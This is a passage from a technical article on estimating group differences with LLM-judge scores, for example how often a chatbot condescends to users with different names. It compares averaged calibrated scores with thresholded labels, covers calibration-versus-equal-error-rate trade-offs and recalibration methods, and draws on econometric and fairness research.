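and the soft gap is D × true gap. For the judge of condescension, the mean score is 0.345 on condescending answers and 0.073 on harmless ones. D is therefore 0.27, which turns the true 8 points into 2.2.

This much is true of any score, calibrated or not. Pooled calibration pins D down further. Write π for the base rate of the whole pool, with s and Y again for the score and the human label. Because E[Y | s] = s, E[sY] = E[s²], and the mean score of true cases is E[s²]/π. The mean score over the pool is π, so the mean score of non-cases is (π − E[s²])/(1 − π). Subtracting the second from the first gives

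D = (E[s²] − π²) / (π(1 − π)) = Var(s) / Var(Y).

D is thus the share of the variance in the human labels that the score explains. It equals 1 only if every score is 0 or 1 and matches the human label, and it is 0 for the judge that scores every answer 0.10. The best of Lyu and Thompson's judges explained only 8.5% of the variance in workers' ratings. A judge that explained that share of the variance in a yes-or-no label would report a 10-point gap as 0.85 points.

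This result also has a precedent in economics. In *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, Hyslop and Imbens (2001) analysed data in which the recorded value is the best prediction of the true value given limited information. They suggest that survey respondents who are unsure of an answer know this and give their best estimate. The error in such answers is uncorrelated with the reported value but correlated with the true value, which is the reverse of ordinary random error. When a regression's outcome contains this kind of error, the estimated effects shrink towards zero.

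Nalewaik (2008), in *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression*, describes the same error in American economic statistics. The first official estimates of output growth rest on incomplete data and vary less than the revised ones. When Nalewaik regressed growth on stock or bond prices, the coefficients were smaller with the early estimates than with the revised ones. The shrinkage occurs when the explanatory variable carries information that the measured outcome lacks. In a bias evaluation, group membership is such a variable. A judge that scores an ambiguous answer 0.25 in both groups has left out the fact that such answers are condescending more often when they go to A names. (Scores calibrated within each group do include it, and they can't also satisfy equal error rates unless the base rates are equal or the judge is perfect.)

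Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, similarly notes that a change in the share of positives degrades a classifier's calibrated probabilities as well as its hard labels. According to Yeste and Rosso, other researchers later measured a bias of this kind in averaged probabilities. Forman and those researchers looked at one sample at a time rather than at differences between groups.

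### The best threshold is at the base rate

A score of 0.7 exceeds 70% of the thresholds between 0 and 1, so an evaluator who applied every threshold to an answer and averaged the hard labels would get the answer's score back. The soft gap is therefore the average of the hard gaps over all thresholds, and D is likewise the average of J. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so hard labels at some threshold always do at least as well as averaging the scores.

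With pooled calibration, J is highest when the threshold equals the pooled base rate. Suppose the evaluator lowers the threshold enough to turn one more band of answers from no to yes. In the example of the two sets of names, the middle band contains 60 of the 200 condescending answers and 180 of the 1,800 harmless ones. Labelling the band yes raises sensitivity by 30 points and lowers specificity by 10, so J rises by 0.20. J rises whenever the band contains a larger fraction of the true cases than of the non-cases, which means cases are more common in the band than in the pool. If the score is calibrated, these are the bands with scores above the base rate, so J rises as the threshold comes down to the base rate and falls as the threshold drops further.

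The base rate in that example is 10%. At a threshold of 0.1, J is 0.65 and the hard gap is 5.2 points, compared with 3.6 at the threshold of 0.4 and 2.2 for the averaged scores. An evaluator with well-calibrated scores can find this threshold by averaging them over the pool, because that mean equals the base rate.

The difference between hard and soft estimates is easiest to see with a judge that has only two signals, yes and no. Suppose that two groups of equal size have base rates of 50% and 30%, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 in both. The signal is yes for 45% of the first group and 31% of the second, so hard labels give an estimated gap of 14 points when the true gap is 20.

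We now calibrate the signal on the pool. Of the responses with a yes signal, 84% are true cases, so each gets a score of 0.84. Of those with a no signal, 13% are true cases, so each gets 0.13. The mean scores for the two groups are 45% and 35%, a soft gap of 10 points. The judge's mistakes make the hard gap 6 points smaller than the true gap, and the soft gap is another 4 points smaller because the two scores are 0.71 apart instead of 1. Applying any threshold between 0.13 and 0.84 to the scores restores the hard gap of 14 points.

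In this example, recalibrating the judge makes the measured gap less accurate. If the judge had originally scored every yes signal 1 and every no signal 0, its scores would have been badly overconfident, but their averages would have shown the 14-point gap. Collot and colleagues suggest that evaluators who average scores should check that the scores are calibrated across the whole range, but a judge can pass that check on pooled data while its average scores still miss most of the gap.

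Averaging does better when the alternative is a badly placed threshold. Suppose that the base rates are 15% and 5%, again in groups of equal size, and that the judge's signal is low, middle or high. The signals have these probabilities:

| Signal | True cases | Non-cases | Score after pooled calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.195 | 0.29 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.69 |

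Most true cases produce a middle signal. This signal is good evidence of the behaviour, but the behaviour is so rare that most responses with a middle signal are still harmless. A threshold of 0.5 discards all of these responses, including most of the true cases. The estimates compare as follows.

| Estimate | Overall rate | Gap in points | Ratio between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 10% | 10.0 | 3.0 |
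| Hard labels, threshold 0.5 | 1.5% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Hard labels, threshold 0.1 | 26% | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Mean score | 10% | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Averaging the scores doubles the gap found at the default threshold of 0.5, but setting the threshold at the base rate triples it again. An evaluator who compared averaging only with the 0.5 threshold would correctly conclude that averaging helps, but would miss that the base-rate threshold works better.

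No estimate is best in every column. The threshold of 0.1 comes closest to the true gap but overstates the overall rate by a factor of 2.6, because it accepts many false alarms in both groups. The threshold of 0.5 nearly erases the gap but preserves the ratio best, because the ratio depends on the size of the false alarm rate relative to J, and a high threshold produces few false alarms. An evaluator who reports that one group gets a behaviour "twice as often" therefore wants a different threshold from one who reports a difference in points.

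### Detecting a gap and measuring its size

An estimate that shrinks the gap may also shrink the noise. When an evaluator only wants to know whether a gap exists, the size of the measured gap matters only relative to its standard error. For a small gap, the number of responses needed to detect it is inversely proportional to the squared correlation between the measurement and the human label. A score with pooled calibration has a squared correlation of D, the highest that any use of the same scores, including a threshold, can achieve.

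In the example with three signals, detecting the gap takes about 15% more responses with a threshold of 0.1 than with averaged scores, and about 3.4 times as many with a threshold of 0.5. The soft gap is therefore the most sensitive test of whether a gap exists, although it estimates the gap's size poorly. The same calculation weakens the case for choosing judges by J. Collot and colleagues' Judge A preserves a quarter more of the gap than Judge B, but using it would reduce the number of responses needed by only about 2%, because the two judges' labels correlate almost equally with the human labels (0.43 and 0.42).

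The low noise of soft scores can also make a wrong estimate look reliable. Nalewaik warns that when an outcome lacks signal, the standard errors become too small and can mislead. With 1,000 responses per group, the 95% confidence interval for the soft gap in the three-signal example runs from about 0.8 to 3.1 points. The interval is narrow and excludes zero, but it is far below the true gap of 10 points.

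### When the error rates differ

All of this depends on equal error rates, and much of the evidence for methods that assume them comes from experiments designed to guarantee them. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) points out that most published tests of the standard correction for classifier errors used controlled settings where only the base rate changed. It adds that poor results in other settings should not be surprising.

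Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out what happens to a judge's hard labels when the condition fails. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, compares two versions of a product, but the algebra is the same for two groups of users:

hard gap = J for B × true gap + (difference in sensitivity) × p − (difference in specificity) × (1 − p),

where p is group A's base rate and both differences are A minus B. In Schultzberg's example, a new version of an AI support agent gives good answers 65% of the time, 2 points more than the old one. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the old version's answers, so with equal error rates the improvement would shrink to 1.7 points. If the judge is just 3 points less sensitive to good answers from the new version, the measured difference becomes −0.25 points, and the improvement looks like a small decline.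 Judging more answers doesn't help, because it only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

The formula also shows that when a behaviour is rare, and p is therefore small, a difference in specificity between groups changes the measured gap much more than an equal difference in sensitivity. In the example of the two sets of names, raising the judge's specificity on A answers from 0.95 to 0.992 would remove the hard gap of 3.6 points. Removing it by changing sensitivity instead would require the share of condescending answers to A names that the judge catches to fall from 50% to 24%. Unequal false positive rates can also produce a gap where none exists. If 6% of answers are condescending in both groups and the judge wrongly flags 8% of harmless answers to A names and 5% of those to B names, the evaluator will measure a gap of 2.8 points.

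Meyer and Mittag tested the assumption by matching two American household surveys to administrative records from Illinois and Maryland that show which households received food stamps. About 26% of recipient households in the first survey and 39% in the second did not report the benefit, while only 2% to 3% of non-recipients wrongly reported it. J was therefore about 0.72 in the first survey and 0.58 in the second.

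Meyer and Mittag first added errors to the true records at these rates, the same for every household. The precisely estimated effects shrank by about 28% and 42%, as the formula predicts. The gap by age shrank less in the real survey answers. According to the administrative records, households headed by someone aged 50 or over were 11.7 percentage points less likely to receive food stamps in the first sample and 12.6 points less likely in the second, after adjustment for income and state. The surveys showed gaps of 10.5 and 9.9 points, only 10% and 22% smaller, because misreporting was related to the households' characteristics in a way that cancelled part of the shrinkage. Dividing the survey gaps by J, as the formula suggests, would have given 14.6 and 17.1 points, further from the truth than the raw survey answers.

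The errors can also add to a gap. In the first survey, households in Maryland appeared 2.2 points less likely to receive food stamps than those in Illinois, but the records showed a difference of only 0.3 points. The 0.3-point estimate has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the size of this distortion is uncertain, but the errors didn't shrink the gap. An AI example of unequal errors comes from Kashif and colleagues' study, where two judges labelled most refusals as unbiased.

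### Cutting a noisy rating makes the error rates unequal

A judge can measure severity with the same error in every group and still have unequal error rates when it assigns labels. Epidemiologists discovered this when they split continuous measurements, such as dietary intake, into categories. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, explain that people close to a category boundary are the most likely to be put in the wrong category. If one group has more people close to the boundary, more of them will be misclassified, even when the error in the original measurement is the same for everyone.

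In *A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error*, Heavner and Burstyn (2015) demonstrated the effect on a simulated population of a million children. Each child had some exposure to a harmful substance, measured with the same amount of random error whether or not the child later scored high on a scale of autism-related traits. They then split the measured exposure into "exposed" and "unexposed" at 61 different cutoffs. Sensitivity was higher among the high-scoring children, and specificity among the rest. The high-scoring children had more exposure on average, so those who were truly exposed tended to be further above the cutoff, where a random error was less likely to change their category.

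The same thing happens to condescension. This example uses the two bell curves of severity from before, but puts the same random error in the judge's ratings instead of the human ones. The judge treats equally severe answers alike in both groups. With the cutoff at 2 standard deviations above B's mean, its error rates are as follows.

| | Answers to A names | Answers to B names |
|---|---|---|
| Truly above the cutoff | 3.6% | 2.3% |
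| Sensitivity | 64.3% | 63.6% |
| False alarm rate | 8.1% | 6.6% |
| Judge's rating above the cutoff | 10.2% | 7.9% |

The false alarm rates differ because A's harmless and mildly condescending answers lie a little closer to the cutoff, so random error pushes more of them over it. An auditor who saw only the false alarm rates might wrongly conclude that the judge is biased against group A's answers. J is about 0.57 in each group. If the error rates were equal, a J of that size would reduce the true gap of 1.3 points to 0.8, but the hard-label gap is 2.3 points.

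At the cut midway between the two means, J is about 0.5, which would shrink the true gap of 8.0 points to 4.0. The measured hard gap is 5.6 points. Dividing that by J would give about 11 points, which is too high because, as with the food stamps, the unequal errors have already offset part of the shrinkage.

Equal error rates are therefore doubtful for any behaviour that comes in degrees, even if the judge ignores the group. They are more plausible for something like refusal, but they also require the refusals to be similar across groups. If a chatbot refuses one group bluntly and gives the other vague half-answers that human readers also count as refusals, a judge that misses the vague ones will be less sensitive for the second group.

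## When the scores are calibrated within every group

Within-group calibration is the main alternative to equal error rates. It means that a given score corresponds to the same chance of condescension for the A names and the B names. If it holds, averaging the scores gives the right gap, but applying a threshold can shrink, preserve or inflate it.

### Why the soft gap is right

Take the answers to A names that score 0.3. If 30% of them are condescending, their scores add up to the number of condescending answers among them. The same holds for every other score, so all the scores in group A add up to its number of true cases, and its mean score equals its base rate. In symbols, with s for the score, Y for the true label and G for the group,

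E[s | G] = E[ E[Y | s, G] | G ] = E[Y | G].

Subtracting group B's mean from group A's shows that the soft gap equals the true gap. In a finite sample, the soft gap varies by chance around the true gap.

Calibrated scores can give the exact gap between two groups even if every response within a group gets the same score. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, imagine an algorithm that predicts rain a year ahead. For each of ten winter days, it gives a probability of 0.8 in city A and 0.2 in city B, and it rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones within either city, but they are calibrated in each, so the difference between their averages, 0.6, equals the difference in the share of rainy days.

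Averaging also works under a weaker condition. The definitions of the two gaps imply that

true gap − soft gap = E[Y − s | A] − E[Y − s | B],

so the soft gap is right whenever the mean of (true label minus score) is the same in both groups. A judge whose scores are 5 points too high for everyone gets both rates wrong and the gap right. Scores that are too high in one band and too low in another can cancel as well. In the example of the two sets of names, the mean of label minus score was +2.9 points for the A names and −2.9 for the B names. The difference, 5.8 points, is what the soft gap of 2.2 points lacked.

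Research on algorithmic fairness defines two related conditions. *Multiaccuracy*, as *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) defines it, requires the average prediction to be close to the average outcome in every group of a chosen collection, without conditioning on the predicted value. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, requires calibration in every group of the collection. The groups may overlap, so an evaluator can estimate gaps by nationality, by age and by both together. Multiaccuracy is sufficient for an accurate soft gap but not necessary, because the gap is also accurate when the mean of label minus score is equal across groups without being near zero. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration, the stricter condition, to judge models and defines a judge's bias on a group as the mean of label minus score in the group's worst band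 of scores.

### What a threshold does to calibrated scores

Meyer and Mittag's general formula holds for calibrated scores too. A group's share of yeses exceeds its base rate by its false alarms minus its misses. If that balance, as a share of all the group's responses, is its *net error*, then

hard gap = true gap + net error in A − net error in B.

When error rates are equal across groups, the group with the higher base rate always has the lower net error, so the gap shrinks. If error rates differ between groups, the difference in net errors can have either sign.

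In the condescension example, the error in the hard gap changes sign if the evaluator recalibrates the judge's scores separately for each group. The top band then scores 0.62 for A names and 0.39 for B names, and every other band scores below 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 gives a yes label to 113 of the 1,000 answers to A names and to none of the answers to B names. The hard gap is now 11.3 points, compared with a true gap of 8 and a gap of 3.6 from the original hard labels. Group A has 43 false alarms and 70 misses, a net error of −2.7 points, and group B has no false alarms and 60 misses, a net error of −6.0 points. The difference between these errors makes the hard gap 3.3 points too large. In the rain example, the same threshold would predict rain every day in city A and never in city B, a gap of 100 points instead of 60.

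For a smoother example, suppose each group's scores follow a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1. With parameters a and 10 − a, the mean score is a/10. Because the scores are calibrated within the group, the group's base rate is also a/10. With a threshold of 0.5, the results for groups with different base rates are as follows, in percent of all responses.

| Base rate | Labelled yes | False alarms | Misses | Net error |
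|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 18.9 | −18.0 |
| 30 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 24.8 | −21.0 |
| 40 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 24.9 | −14.6 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 0.0 |

The true gap and the soft gap between neighbouring rows are both always 10 points. The hard gap is 7.0 points between the groups at 20% and 30%, 16.4 between 30% and 40%, and 24.6 between 40% and 50%.

The hard gap depends on how many scores cross the threshold when the base rate rises. At a base rate of 20%, nearly all the scores are well below the threshold of 0.5. Raising the base rate to 30% moves most scores closer to the threshold but few over it, so the hard labels miss part of the increase. Between 40% and 50%, most scores are around 0.5, so a small rise in many scores turns many noes into yeses. Roughly, a threshold inflates a small gap when the density of scores at the threshold is above 1, which is the density of scores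 spread evenly from 0 to 1. The density at 0.5 is 0.3 for the group with a base rate of 20%, about 1.0 at 30%, 2.0 at 40% and 2.5 at 50%. Lyu and Thompson note the same effect in real judges near the acceptance threshold.

Moving the threshold changes the hard gap just as much. For the groups at 20% and 30%, it is 2.1 points at a threshold of 0.6, 16.1 at 0.4, 30.0 at 0.25 and 17.2 at 0.1. Its average over all thresholds is 10 points, because that average always equals the soft gap. So unless the hard gap is the same at every threshold, it is too large at some and too small at others. A threshold of 0.25, the pooled base rate if the groups are equal in size, was the best choice for a judge with equal error rates and pooled calibration, but here it triples the gap.

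A threshold that gets the overall rate right can still get the gap wrong. In this pair, a threshold of about 0.34 labels 25% of all responses yes, matching the true overall rate. But it labels about 14% of one group and 36% of the other yes, so the gap is 23 points. The misses and false alarms cancel out across the pool but not within either group. Yeste and Rosso tried this kind of threshold on their manifestos and news articles, setting it separately for each value so that the classifier found the value as often as the annotators had. The total number of value mentions came within 1% of the annotators' count, but differences between languages shrank by about 40%.

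*SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a database fit a description, shows how much real counts can vary with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.35, chosen on other data, the median error of the thresholded count was 21.6%, lower than with averaged probabilities. The error was 157.5% at 0.1 and 88.3% at 0.9. The system averages probabilities because the thresholded counts were so sensitive to the threshold and their confidence intervals were too narrow. These are errors in single counts rather than in gaps between groups, but a threshold that works well for one group's scores may work badly for another's.

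Benger and Ligett (2026) also point out in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that applying a single threshold to scores that are perfectly calibrated within each group generally gives labels whose reliability differs between groups. In the Beta example, 19% of the "no" labels are wrong in the group with a base rate of 20%, compared with 27% in the group with a base rate of 30%.

### How many responses it takes to detect the gap

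Calibrated scores have a further advantage, which is precision. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap between the groups at 20% and 30%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of responses needed in each group is approximately

7.85 × (variance in A + variance in B) / (measured gap)²,

where the factor 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level.

| Measurement | Measured gap | Variances in the two groups | Responses per group |
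|---|---|---|---|
| Soft scores | 10.0 points | 0.015 and 0.019 | 27 |
| Hard labels, threshold 0.5 | 7.0 points | 0.019 and 0.082 | 161 |
| Error-free human labels | 10.0 points | 0.16 and 0.21 | 291 |

A human label is a yes or a no, even for a kind of answer that human readers find condescending 30% of the time. Ten such answers might get one yes or five, even if the labels contain no errors. The judge gives each of these answers a score of 0.3, so averaging scores instead of labels removes this variation. In the Beta example, the variation of labels around the scores makes up ten elevenths of the labels' total variance, so using the scores cuts the variance by a factor of about eleven.

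The saving assumes that the evaluator already knows the scores are calibrated in both groups, which has to be established with human labels. If the evaluator instead estimates each group's mean of label minus score from a random labelled sample and uses it to correct the soft gap, detecting the gap would take about 264 labelled responses per group, even with unlimited scored responses. That is only slightly fewer than the 291 needed without a judge. The large saving therefore depends on reusing an existing calibration that still holds for the groups being compared.

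*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on such reuse. Pinterest runs about 100 experiments a day in which it needs to measure how much of the content shown to each group of users falls into a category such as AI-generated images. The company sorts the content into buckets by a classifier's score. It has a language model label a daily sample of all traffic, calculates the share of true cases in each bucket, and applies those shares to every group in every experiment. Because the system counts the content in each bucket from complete logs, the stated uncertainty in its estimates comes entirely from the calibration.

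In one experiment, Pinterest showed the treatment group less of one category by filtering out content with high scores. Direct labelling by the language model, which serves as the reference, put the category at 3.61% of the content in the control group and 2.91% in the treatment group, a gap of 0.70 points. The reused calibration gave 3.81% and 2.78%, a gap of 1.03 points. In a parallel test with another category, the gap was 0.31 points by direct labelling and 0.49 by the reused calibration. Three of the four reused-calibration estimates lay inside the reference's 95% interval, the fourth fell just below it, and both methods showed that the filters worked. But the estimates were slightly too high for one group and slightly too low for the other, which made the gap about 50% larger. Chance may explain part of this, since the reference is itself estimated from samples. Still, when the gap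 is much smaller than the rates, accurate estimates of each group's rate are only weak evidence that the estimated gap is accurate.

Fiedler shows that sharing one calibration across two evaluated models can even give the estimated difference between them the wrong sign, with high apparent confidence.

### Why an evaluator cannot assume both

When base rates differ between groups, only a perfect judge can have both scores calibrated within every group and equal error rates across groups. This follows from two results already given. If the error rates are equal, the soft gap is D times the true gap, where D is the mean score of true cases minus the mean score of non-cases. If the scores are calibrated within each group, the soft gap equals the true gap. When the true gap isn't zero, both results can hold only if D is 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every true case must then score 1 and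 every non-case must score 0.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the result in a slightly different way. Let x be the average score of non-cases and y the average score of true cases, and suppose that x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's mean score equal its base rate p, so

(1 − p)x + p y = p.

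With base rates of 20% and 30%, this gives 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the judge is perfect. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and imperfect scores can satisfy them, for example if every response gets the base rate as its score.

Both proofs work under weaker assumptions than equal error rates and calibration. They use equal error rates only for the equal average scores, and calibration only for the correct group means. Instead of correct group means, the first proof needs only a correct gap between them. The conflict therefore remains if an evaluator weakens multicalibration to multiaccuracy, or even to the condition that the soft gap is correct.

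The argument grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's defenders replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings go together. For hard labels, with PPV standing for the share of yeses that are correct,

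false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity.

In the Florida data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and sensitivity were the same in both groups, then by the formula the false alarm rate would be 63% higher for Black defendants. The two groups could have equal false alarm rates only if their sensitivity or PPV differed.

The same thing happens in the Beta example. In the group with a base rate of 20%, true cases score 0.27 on average and non-cases 0.18. In the group with a base rate of 30%, the averages are 0.36 and 0.27. Harmless answers in the second group therefore get the same average score as condescending answers in the first. An auditor who compared the scores of harmless answers would find the judge harsher on the second group, even though its scores give exactly the right gap. A judge that never sees the users' names can produce this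 pattern if one group receives more borderline answers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make the same point with their rain forecasts. The mayor of city A might complain that her city's sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than city B's, but nobody could have told the sunny days from the wet ones in advance.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If calibration and equal average scores nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or the judge is nearly perfect. This doesn't help much when measuring a small gap. With base rates of 6.5% and 6.0%, a judge can come so close to meeting both conditions that you couldn't tell from a labelled sample of ordinary size which one fails. But the soft gap is 0.5 points if the scores are calibrated within each group, and about 0.14 points if the error rates are equal and D is 0.27.

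### Which assumption suits which behaviour

In *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, Card and Smith (2018) suggest choosing an assumption based on where the labels come from. *Intrinsic* labels, such as the identity of a text's author, exist before the text and shape it. For these, it can be reasonable to assume that texts with the same label look alike in every collection, which is the basis for equal error rates. *Extrinsic* labels are judgements that readers make from the text. Card and Smith argue that the chance of a given extrinsic label depends only on the text, so the relation from text to label should stay the same when the mix of texts changes. Human readers' judgements of condescension are extrinsic labels.

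That favours calibrated scores, but it doesn't guarantee calibration within each group. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, explain why. A judge gives each text a single number, so two quite different texts can get the same score. Suppose the judge gives 0.25 both to oversimplified answers and to answers that praise the user too warmly, and that human readers find 40% of the first kind and 10% of the second condescending. If users with A names get mostly the first kind and users with B names mostly the second, 0.25 is too low for A and too high for B, even though every reader judges the text alone. A judge that captured everything the readers respond to would not have this problem.

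If the readers also see who the user is and take that into account, the judge would need the same information. Benger and Ligett proved in earlier work that full within-group calibration may be impossible when the data available for prediction do not fully encode the group.

Wu and Resnick ran simulations to measure the error that results from choosing the wrong method. In each simulation, they generated two datasets of 20,000 items and used the first, which had known labels, to estimate the share of true cases in the second. In half of the simulations, the score distributions among true cases and among non-cases were the same in both datasets, as equal error rates require. In the other half, the calibration was the same in both. One method applied the first dataset's calibration to the second and averaged the calibrated scores. The other took the two score distributions from the first dataset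 and estimated the share from the mixture of them that best matched the scores in the second.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True share, first dataset | True share, second dataset | Estimate from calibration | Estimate from score distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
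| Calibration | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Calibration | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

Assuming that calibration is stable when the score distributions stay fixed instead makes a difference look too small. With the weak classifier, this mistake turned a true difference of 40 points into about 4. The opposite mistake makes a difference look too large, and it turned a true difference of 2 points into about 67. With the strong classifier, the same two mistakes caused errors of 7 and 3 points.

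## Obtaining soft scores and checking them in each group

Wu and Resnick knew which assumption held in each of their simulations because they had generated the data. An evaluator with a real judge has to find out by comparing soft scores with human labels in each group. The evaluator can get the soft scores in several ways, which can give quite different numbers for the same answer.

### Where soft scores come from

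The most direct way to get a soft score is from the judge's *token probabilities*. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose an evaluator asks whether an answer is condescending, and the judge puts 27% on "yes", 63% on "no" and 10% on other words. Dividing 27% by the 90% that went to the two verdicts gives a soft score of 0.30. This takes only one call to the judge per answer. But the score is the probability that the judge would say yes, which may be very different from the share of such answers that human readers find condescending. Some models also don't expose their token probabilities, such as GPT-5, which Anthropic used as a second grader.

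An evaluator without access to token probabilities can ask the judge the same question several times and use the share of yeses. Ten calls give a score in steps of 0.1, but cost ten times as much as one. For measuring a gap, one call per answer may be enough. At a *temperature* of 1, the judge samples its verdict from its unchanged token probabilities. It therefore says yes to the answer above 30% of the time, and over many answers the expected share of yeses equals the mean soft score. At temperature 0, the judge always gives the likelier verdict, which is equivalent to applying a threshold of 0.5. Two evaluators who each collect one verdict per answer may therefore measure different gaps, one soft and one hard, because they used different temperatures and neither reported them.

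An evaluator can also ask the judge to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, but judges tend to overstate their confidence. Alternatively, the evaluator can have the judge rate each answer on several criteria, then average the ratings and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Such a rubric average isn't a probability. A score of 0.5 might mean the answer breaks half of the criteria, and human readers might call 10% or 90% of such answers condescending.

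The last source is a *probe*, a small statistical model that predicts from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right. If the probe gives the verdict a probability c of being right, the soft score is c when the verdict is yes and 1 − c when it is no.

### When the judge reasons before its verdict

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how much is lost by keeping only a judge's most likely verdict. They had four judges rate responses from 1 to 9 or compare them in pairs, and checked whether the response that human labels marked as better came out ahead. Averaging over the judge's probabilities was more accurate than taking its most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o rated responses one at a time without reasoning first, its accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 88.0% with the average and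 84.0% with the most likely rating. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 79.3% with the average and 72.2% with the most likely rating. Ties explain most of the difference. GPT-4o's most likely rating was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs, and the average was still 72% accurate on those pairs.

These results concern only the order of two responses. The study's other finding matters more for estimating gaps. When a judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, its probabilities concentrate more on one option, because the verdict only states the conclusion that the reasoning has already reached. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities over the ratings averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. When GPT-4o chose between two responses, the figure fell from 0.065 to 0.002.

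If nearly every score is close to 0 or 1, the mean score is close to the share of hard yeses at a threshold of 0.5, so the soft gap and the hard gap are nearly equal. A judge that reasons before giving a verdict will produce this agreement whether or not its verdicts are right, so the agreement is not evidence that they are.

To get the spread back, the evaluator can sample several lines of reasoning and average the verdicts, or leave out the reasoning. Leaving it out improved accuracy in 30 of the 40 cases where judges gave numerical scores and the researchers averaged over the probabilities. But when the small judge Prometheus 2 had to choose directly between two responses on the benchmark MT-Bench, leaving out the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 75.4% to 33.4%.

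A probe can recover some uncertainty after the judge has finished reasoning. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the last token's activations and found that activations from the middle layers worked best. They compared the probes with the judge's stated confidence and with the share of ten repeated samples that agreed on a verdict. The table gives the calibration error for one judge, Llama 70B. Calibration error is the average distance, over bands of similar confidence, between the mean confidence and the share of correct verdicts.

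| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness (used in training) | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE Preference (used in training) | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench (new to the probe) | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench (new to the probe) | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe did this with about a tenth of the compute that repeated sampling needs. It did worse on RewardBench, an easier benchmark. The judges are usually right there, so their high stated confidence is nearly justified, and the probe's confidence is too low.

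The probe's better calibration didn't make its confidence more informative than stated confidence. On JudgeBench, both ranked a right verdict above a wrong one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If confidence hardly varies between verdicts, the soft scores take only two values, one for yes and one for no. The judge with two signals had such scores, and its soft gap was further from the truth than its hard gap. A probe also requires labelled data and access to the judge's activations, and it may need retraining whenever the judge changes.

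### Recalibrating on the pool and by group

Soft scores from any of these sources usually need *recalibration*. The evaluator uses a labelled sample to learn how the scores relate to human labels, then replaces each score with the share of cases expected to be true at that score.

*Platt scaling* does this with a straight line. It converts each score s to its log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), and fits a logistic regression of the human label on the result:

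log-odds of new score = a + b × log-odds of old score.

A slope b below 1 corrects overconfidence by pulling extreme scores towards the middle, and the intercept a moves all the scores up or down. The method estimates only these two numbers, so it needs relatively few labels, but it can't correct a distortion of any other shape.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of the behaviour. It sorts the labelled responses by score, and wherever the share of true cases falls as the score rises, it merges the neighbouring responses and gives each the average of their labels, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. For example, five responses might score 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with human labels of no, yes, no, yes and yes. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so both responses get 0.5, and the new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method can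 fit any rising curve, but with so few labels the new scores mostly reflect chance.

Both methods make the mean new score equal the share of true cases in the sample used for fitting. If the evaluator fits them on the pool, the overall rate is right but the gap can still be wrong, as with the two sets of names. Fitting them separately on a random sample from each group makes each group's mean score match its share of true cases in that sample.

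Fitting each group separately leaves fewer labels for each fit. A compromise is to share the slope and give group A an extra intercept c:

log-odds of new score = a + b × log-odds of old score + c (for group A only).

For the two sets of names, b is 1 and c is 0.94. The formula then turns a score of 0.25 into 0.33 for the A names and 0.16 for the B names, which are the true shares in that band.

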